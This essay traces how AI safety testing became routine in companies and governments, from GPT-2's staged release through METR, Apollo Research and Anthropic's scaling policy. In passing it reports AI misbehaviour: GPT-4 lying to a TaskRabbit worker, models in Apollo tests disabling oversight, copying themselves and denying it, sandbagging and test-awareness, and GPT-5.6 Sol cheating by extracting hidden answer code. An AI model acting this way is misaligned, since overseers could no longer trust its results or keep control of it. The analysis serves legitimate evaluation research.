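# How AI Safety Evaluation Became an Institution in Companies and Governments

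## What frontier safety testing is and how it began

Frontier safety testing means checking the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards, usually before the public can use them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A safety evaluation is a single test designed to judge the risk from such a model. Testing began as an occasional project for a few researchers, but by 2026 it had become a routine step before release, with its own teams, written policies, government bodies and laws.

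### One test, from threat to decision

Most evaluations follow the same steps. Testers choose a risk, turn it into something they can observe and count, measure it, and compare the result with a standard of "safe enough". *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes a directed test in roughly this way and stresses that none of these choices is neutral. The cyberattack test in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a good example to follow from beginning to end.

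The threat was that a model might make serious cyberattacks cheaper. Google's staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, split each into seven phases, and asked one or two experts per case what each phase had cost. They also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. Google had already defined a "critical capability level" for this threat, which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A lower alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.

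Google and an outside partner built 50 hacking challenges to test four skills that such attacks require: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Twelve were hard, at the level of an experienced professional. The model could run commands and scripts and search the web. It had 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have succeeded the intended way, and counted both as solved. The score put the model over the alert threshold.

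Google released Gemini 3 Pro anyway, with protections against cyber misuse. The company had expected its first set of challenges to become too easy, so it had prepared 13 harder ones that simulate whole multi-stage attacks. The model completed none of them from start to finish, and the experts therefore concluded that it had still not reached the critical level.

No number of solved puzzles translates directly into "severe scale", so experts had to use judgement to interpret the score of 11 out of 12. They relied on preliminary results from a new test whose details Google had not yet published. Relying on such a test isn't necessarily a fault, since a company that kept only its old one would have learned less. But the need for judgement gives the people who interpret a score considerable power over what follows from it.

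### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The hacking test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model could do or assist serious harm. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do. Behaviour can get worse while measured capability stays about the same, as Google found when it tested for manipulation. In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. To measure capability, Google then ran a study with 610 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot while the others read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. On most measures, the chatbots changed opinions and actions more than the flashcards did, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly better at this than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

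Developers sometimes excuse a model's bad tendency on the grounds that the model is too weak to do much harm with it. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google still judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model solved only 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness (working out and using facts about its own setting) and 1 of 4 in stealth. The argument is reasonable, but it won't hold for a later model that is better at hiding.

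Safeguard tests try to get past the finished product's refusals and filters. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, separates these from capability tests mainly by timing. A "maximal capability evaluation" takes place before the developer adds safeguards and uses every available means to find the upper limit of what the model can do. A "safeguard evaluation" takes place afterwards, and again whenever the developer changes the model, its tools or its protections. The taxonomy also includes the "uplift study", which measures how much better people do at a risky task with the model than without it.

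The same document sorts tests by method. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that allow comparison across models and over time. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries, which is better for finding unexpected problems than for measuring how common they are. Controlled trials assign some human participants to use the model and others to work without it. The Forum's objectives do not list behaviour separately. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) uses three categories that are closer to the ones used here: "abuse potential", "concerning propensities" and "dual-use capabilities".

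Some of these tests take far more resources than others, so developers tend to begin with the least demanding. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a developer can often clear a weaker model just by showing that it scores below one already judged safe. If that fails, the developer can test for a bottleneck, a skill the attack can't proceed without. Simulating a large part of the attack takes the most resources. Of Google's two sets of hacking challenges, the older tests single bottleneck skills and the newer simulates whole attacks.

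Safety testing depends on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, but it may also mean that the model refused to answer, that the tester prompted it poorly, or that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance. Safety tests run before then could have underestimated what it was able to do.

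The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 2%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is about 18% in ten attempts and about 98% in 200. The last figure matters to an attacker who can easily retry.

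Companies have not been equally careful about elicitation. A comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some developers that tested versions of their models without safety training and allowed up to twelve tries at a hacking challenge, and others that reported no tests at all. More recently, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on elicitation and another on deliberate underperformance and models' awareness that they are being tested.

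### When a practice becomes an institution

A practice becomes institutionalised as people come to expect it and it gains standing roles, written procedures, budgets and rules. Five signs of this help in judging the cases that follow.

- **Standing teams.** Someone has testing as a permanent job, ideally someone other than the people who built the model.
- **Written procedures.** A document fixes what the testers do and when. By February 2026 every member firm of the Forum had published a framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).
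- **Budgets.** Money, staff time and computing power are set aside before anyone knows whether the results will be welcome.
- **Outside expectations.** People notice when a test or report is missing. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, Fortune (2025) covered the omission as news, and critics accused the company of breaking public commitments.
- **Legal force.** A developer that skips the step breaks a law.

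Published documents show that testing has become routine. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is an index of short documents on how the company designed and evaluated each model. For the Gemini family alone, it lists sixteen that the company published or updated between January and early November 2026.

However, a practice can show all five signs and still change nothing. Weidinger and colleagues, who found testing in 2023 "heterogeneous and ad hoc", called for routine, standardised evaluation, but listed real consequences as a separate demand. They were right to separate the two, because teams and documents are much easier to create than a willingness to delay a product.

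### From GPT-2 to the GPT-4 system card

Almost none of this existed in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). It held back the larger versions because it feared they would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

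OpenAI used the time between GPT-2 releases to gather evidence. It gave four research institutions access under legal agreements. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news stories they had picked from the model's best output. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two largest versions about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real New York Times articles. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and found that they quickly began to produce text expressing each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy, and watched online forums for signs of misuse. Its staff saw some discussion of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no serious attempts.

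The evidence for release was decent but limited. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that watching public forums reveals little about well-funded state groups. They also acknowledged that keeping the model private was becoming less useful, since outsiders could already build similar models and some had. OpenAI had not said in advance what finding would lead it to withhold the full model, and its own researchers later called for principled ways to make such decisions.

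*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that GPT-2's staged release set off a debate and that some people still recommended the tactic. It also describes a staged release that failed in 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it through a hosted service. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that testers who depend on a company for early access have a reason not to publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

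By 2022 developers were recruiting people to attack their models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compared four kinds of model with different safety treatments, each at three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Among models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to attack. The other kinds, which included a plain model and one instructed to behave well, showed no such trend. This went beyond the earlier work on GPT-2 because red teaming now produced comparisons between models rather than only anecdotes. The team published its methods and 38,961 attacks, hoping that the field would agree on shared norms.

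In August 2022, about seven months before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it. They came from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. The company published the results in March 2023 in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests and safeguards, as part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card covers twelve areas of risk, including false statements, privacy, weapons and economic effects. It also reports an outside test of whether the model could act autonomously.

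The GPT-4 System Card compares answers from an early version of GPT-4 with answers from the release version. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version offered possibilities and the release version refused. When asked for an antisemitic message that Twitter would not remove, even the release version produced a hostile sentence about followers of Judaism. OpenAI said that it picked the examples to illustrate particular concerns, so they show that problems existed but not how often they occurred. To measure frequency, the company used separate automated tests that counted forbidden content across successive versions.

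OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. It did not consider the exercise comprehensive. The stated purposes of the exercise were to understand the model, decide which problems to fix first and build safer versions, and did not include a test that could stop the release.

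### The proposal of May 2023

Two months later, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and research groups set out what such a system would look like. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposed two kinds of test. One was for dangerous capabilities, of which the paper listed nine, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. The other was for "alignment", meaning whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. The paper's rule of thumb was that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned.

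The proposal follows a model through its life:

1. Before a large training run, the developer tests earlier and smaller models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do.
2. During training, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals. Worrying results should delay or pause the run while the developer studies the cause, changes its methods or settles for a weaker model.
3. Before release, the developer's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors all test the model. Their findings feed a risk assessment, which covers whether to release at all and with what guardrails.
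4. Release proceeds gradually. The developer monitors use, designs new tests for whatever it did not foresee, tests significant updates, and can restrict or withdraw the model at any time.
5. Throughout, the developer reports serious findings to other developers, regulators or the public, and tightens security as the danger grows.

In a mature version of the scheme, a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. The paper also suggested testing models before their developers use them internally, since a model used as a coding assistant, for instance, might insert subtle flaws into the company's own code.

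The important change from the GPT-4 card is that results now lead to decisions, some made before the model exists. The paper doesn't say what score should trigger which decision. Companies later began to address this by writing capability thresholds into their policies.

Shevlane and colleagues raised several objections themselves. Testers can't test for a threat that nobody has imagined, and some abilities appear only at a larger scale, which makes forecasts from small models less reliable. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while it is being tested. Developers might train models to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests, and even honest developers who discard every model that fails may select for models that are good at appearing safe. A passed test might also make people more confident than they should be. The group answered that evaluation is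 necessary but not sufficient, which seems correct but gives little guidance on how much weight a good result deserves.

That October, Weidinger and colleagues raised a different objection. They argued that a model's capabilities alone can't establish whether it is safe, because harm also depends on who uses it, for what, and in what kind of society. For example, a test may show that a model writes false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on how a product presents them and what other sources people trust. The May paper had set aside risks that arise mainly from wider social and economic forces, on the grounds that model tests reveal less about them. That choice of scope was defensible, but it also shaped which dangers the new evaluations would be designed to detect.

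It was still unclear who should do the testing. A developer knows its model best and has the deepest access, but it also has a product to sell. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside both the developer and government, avoid that conflict of interest but usually need the developer's permission to access the model. Governments can make testing compulsory. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues urged them to require outside audits of highly capable systems, but described the supply of such auditors as "under-developed". Their main example of outside testing was ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that had examined GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release.

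## METR and the first independent evaluators

ARC Evals began as a side project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded in 2021 to do mostly theoretical work. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, started the project in 2022 to find out what existing models could do. When OpenAI recruited outside experts to examine GPT-4 before its release, her team investigated whether the model could survive and spread without human help.

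### What ARC asked of GPT-4

The question came from a worry about "power-seeking". A system pursuing almost any goal would do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off, so a capable enough system might seek those things without being told to. OpenAI had ARC assess whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, which would be one concrete form of power-seeking.

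ARC's testers built a simple program around the model that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. They tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language-model provider, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. They also tested the model on separate parts of the job, such as writing a phishing message to a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small errands.

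In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, though it did better at some of the steps involved. In the best-known episode, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it asked a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The episode is decent evidence that GPT-4 would lie when a lie was useful, but it does little to show that the model could have completed the task alone, because a researcher was helping it.

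OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 but no way to fine-tune them, or train them further on examples of the task. ARC also never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. A fine-tuned or later version might therefore have done more. ARC treated its findings as preliminary, and in an update that March it warned that people could no longer assume models stronger than GPT-4 and Claude would fail.

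Some readers worried that testing whether a model could escape might help it do so. ARC's researchers answered that the planned release was far riskier than their experiment, and that underestimating a model was the larger danger. They conceded that precautions would matter more with smarter models. Their answer seems right for GPT-4, but it gets weaker as models improve, because a model that really might escape has to be tested in an environment secure enough to contain it.

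By the end of 2023 the team had left ARC and become a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), led by Barnes. METR still lists the March 2023 update on GPT-4 and Claude among its own research.

### Time horizons

The verdict "ineffective" is hard to compare with other results, and readers can't tell from it how far GPT-4 fell short or how soon a successor might succeed. METR later solved this by measuring models in units of human working time.

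*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks. The team used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, and estimated the length of 21 tasks without such timings. Each model tried each task about eight times.

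The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how sharply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a *b* of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so *p* = 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. At the 80% horizon, *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes.

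So a "one-hour" model is dependable only on work much shorter than an hour. Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. They had too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence, though that figure would help people decide whether to leave a model unsupervised.

METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does it mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

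### From seconds to a working week

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the current version reports about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, though it gave up too early more often.

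Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that by early March the leading estimate had risen from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, and that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's newest results, from November, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the journalist Hamza Faisal (2026), drawing on The Information's coverage of those results, puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

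The recent estimates are much less certain than the early ones, mainly because METR has few tasks that are long enough. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). Only five of those 31 had human times that were measured rather than estimated. Switching to the new suite was enough to shorten the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates.

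METR (2026) ran into another problem in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR endorsed none of these numbers. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

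Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too, but this possible bias remains untested.

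The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A run of quick doublings may partly reflect which part of the scale the models were passing through.

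Another limitation is that the tasks are self-contained, and in most of them a program can check the answer. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, though they improved on them at a similar rate. On real work from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, so "a week of human work" means a week for a capable newcomer.

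The gap may be even larger in ordinary office work. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used the companies' internal data to estimate that 80% horizons on real tasks were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. In November METR also asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use. Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier, but METR judged none of the designs good enough to use.

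All this makes the time horizon more useful for forecasting than for deciding whether to approve a particular model. A company that has promised stronger safeguards at some level of ability has to know whether the model has reached that level, and a model's level of ability is what METR can measure least well.

### Apollo Research and the problem of deception

METR concentrated on what models could do, while Apollo Research focused on whether they would deceive the people in charge of them. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues founded Apollo in London in 2023. It started on philanthropic grants, including some from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work. Its main concern is "scheming", in which a model pursues a goal of its own while hiding this from its developers and users.

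Apollo usually builds situations in which a model would benefit from deception. In tests it reported in December 2024, Apollo gave each model a goal and planted files for it to find, which showed, for example, that its developers planned to replace it with a model that had a different goal. Five of the six models schemed in at least one such situation. Some tried to disable what they took to be an oversight mechanism or to copy themselves to another server, and some denied it when questioned. In several of the tests, Apollo had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The results are therefore good evidence that the models could scheme, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in normal use.

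A low rate of deception can be just as hard to interpret. When Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model seldom deceived, but Apollo warned that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for giving outsiders a developer's full internal reports and transcripts, which could help them tell whether a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test.

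METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR also worries about how to interpret a later model that misbehaves much less. Such a model might be safer, or it might have learned to evade the monitoring, and METR considers it impossible to tell which from an ordinary pre-release test.

### Access, time and the right to publish

Charnock and colleagues went through published evaluation reports and existing standards to see what developers actually give outside testers. They sort model access into three depths:

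- **Black-box access** lets testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. It can include versions without safety training.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data.
- **White-box access** opens the model's internal workings in full, along with its safety filters.

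Outside testers can mostly only use a model through an interface. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was generous by that standard. OpenAI let it use the finished model and a "railfree" version, showed it the raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about risk. Three years after the GPT-4 test, METR's list of what it had received still did not include the ability to fine-tune the model. Deeper access matters most for studying rare behaviour. A dangerous answer that turns up once in 10,000 attempts may never appear in a tester's samples, but a tester who can see the model's underlying probabilities can estimate how likely it is.

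Testers also depend on developers for facts about the model, and often can't verify them. In one earlier case, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was better than no information, but METR couldn't check it.

Outside evaluators are just as short of time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR's routine shows why a week is too little. The staff set up access, tune the software around the model on a small set of tasks, run every task in the main set six times, and check suspicious runs by hand for cheating. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day in theory, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. In five working days, a tester can repeat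 an old test but has little chance of designing one for whatever is new in the model.

Developers have some legitimate reasons to limit testers' access. Testers with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and those who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising them takes staff time. A long testing period can delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model during that period, the testers examine a different version from the one the public gets, as happened to ARC with GPT-4.

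Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened what, and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers. This is persuasive about leaks but less so about delay, which better security doesn't shorten. They propose matching access to the stakes. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access might suit a large jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the result. By that standard, a test meant to settle whether a company can release a frontier model needs far more access than outsiders usually get.

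Confidentiality agreements can also limit what testers publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Both sides understood informally that the review was for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

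Anthropic held a similar veto over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined its August 2026 report. It made no redactions. An evaluator with deeper access sees more secrets that the developer can ask it to leave out. METR had deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed.

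METR is funded by donations. It has had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Developers have started to set their own rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it examines and should not depend on it financially.

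## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the policies that followed it

Outside testers could report what a model did, but its developer decided how to respond, usually without having said beforehand which results would change its plans. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish rules for such decisions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company tied safeguards to test results and promised to stop building stronger models if the safeguards weren't ready. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent organization, as Anthropic acknowledged in its remarks for the UK's AI summit that autumn. Policies that link tests to safeguards are now called frontier safety frameworks.

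### Safety levels and a schedule of tests

Anthropic based the policy's structure on biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) covered a class of models and set the safeguards they required. ASL-1 covered systems with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or that could act autonomously to a limited degree. If tests showed that a model had the next level's abilities, Anthropic would not release it or train a stronger one until that level's safeguards were in place.

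Unlike biosafety levels, which describe existing germs, the higher ASLs had to describe models that nobody had built. Anthropic compared this to "building the airplane while flying it" and left ASL-4 and above undefined. This was honest, but it put off the hardest part, so the promise to stop was clear only up to a level whose safeguards the company could already picture.

The schedule of tests depended on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. A model trained with three times the computing power, by a method three times as efficient, has nine times the effective compute. Anthropic would repeat its tests each time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months to catch improvements made after training. The tests were also supposed to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below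 the dangerous level.

The factor of six had to be larger than the factor of four. Suppose a model barely avoids setting off the alarm and would become dangerous with six times its effective compute. By the next test, its successor may have four times as much, which leaves a margin of 6/4, or 1.5. This margin holds only if testers can tell how far a model is from a level of danger that no model has yet reached.

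### Looser rules for testing

In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Staff replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests weren't designed around the sixfold buffer because no available technique could predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, though the weak elicitation seems the most serious.

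Version 2.0, from October 2024, changed the rules accordingly. It extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped both the sixfold buffer and a rule that fixed how much computing power to use for elicitation. Instead of specifying tests in advance, it required Anthropic's staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each "capability threshold", the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The ability to survive and replicate without human help, which ARC had looked for in GPT-4, would now lead to more testing but would not trigger ASL-3 by itself. A new threshold covered models that could greatly speed up AI research.

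Anthropic explained that the short deadlines had made teams test often instead of well, and that fixed methods soon went out of date. Both reasons are convincing, and the positive case also moved the burden of proof onto the company. But it is much easier for outsiders to check whether a company ran a test it had named in advance than to check an overall judgement.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold into two. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built a model at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat came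 mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. It first put the standard into practice that month.

### Claude Opus 4 and the missing proof

A model crossed the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule it out.

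Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer point to low scores to argue that the risk was low. But high scores weren't good evidence of high risk, because someone who gets correct answers may still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

The company had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. They had four layers:

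- **Access controls** adjust the protections to the user, so that a vetted safety tester, for instance, can work with fewer restrictions.
- **Classifiers**, which are separate AI models, check requests and answers as the conversation happens and can stop a dangerous answer midway.
- **Later monitoring** looks at conversations again in more depth. A small, cheap model might scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one.
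- **Rapid response** finds new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and retrains the classifiers against them.

The security plan required more than one person to approve any access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it included decoy copies of the weights to expose intruders.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said that the old rules had pushed it to build increasingly accurate classifiers and that it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but it is believable, because blocking jailbreaks required work from many departments with other priorities, and making that work a condition of release gave them a reason to do it. The episode is good evidence that a written threshold can change what a company builds, at least when the company can afford the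 safeguards.

The policy was much less successful at settling whether the danger was real. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Nine months after the decision, the company still lacked convincing evidence that the risk had been high.

Similar doubts soon arose about the lower of the two AI research thresholds, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but conceded that being confident was getting harder and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

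### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks later, Anthropic gave up the central promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the stricter safeguards into the second group.

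Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, that US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. The research institute RAND had described a security standard that would stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

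Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force in late 2026, adds the argument that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Whether the change was right depends largely on what Anthropic could achieve by pausing alone. If rivals carried on regardless, a pause would hurt Anthropic a great deal and reduce the risk very little. If governments would act on seeing a leading company give up revenue, the promise to pause was most valuable in the case where Anthropic withdrew it. The Opus 4 episode supports both sides. A pause based on such ambiguous evidence would probably have looked like a false alarm. But Anthropic built the safeguards because releases depended on them, and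 staff feel less pressure to meet a goal than to meet a condition of release.

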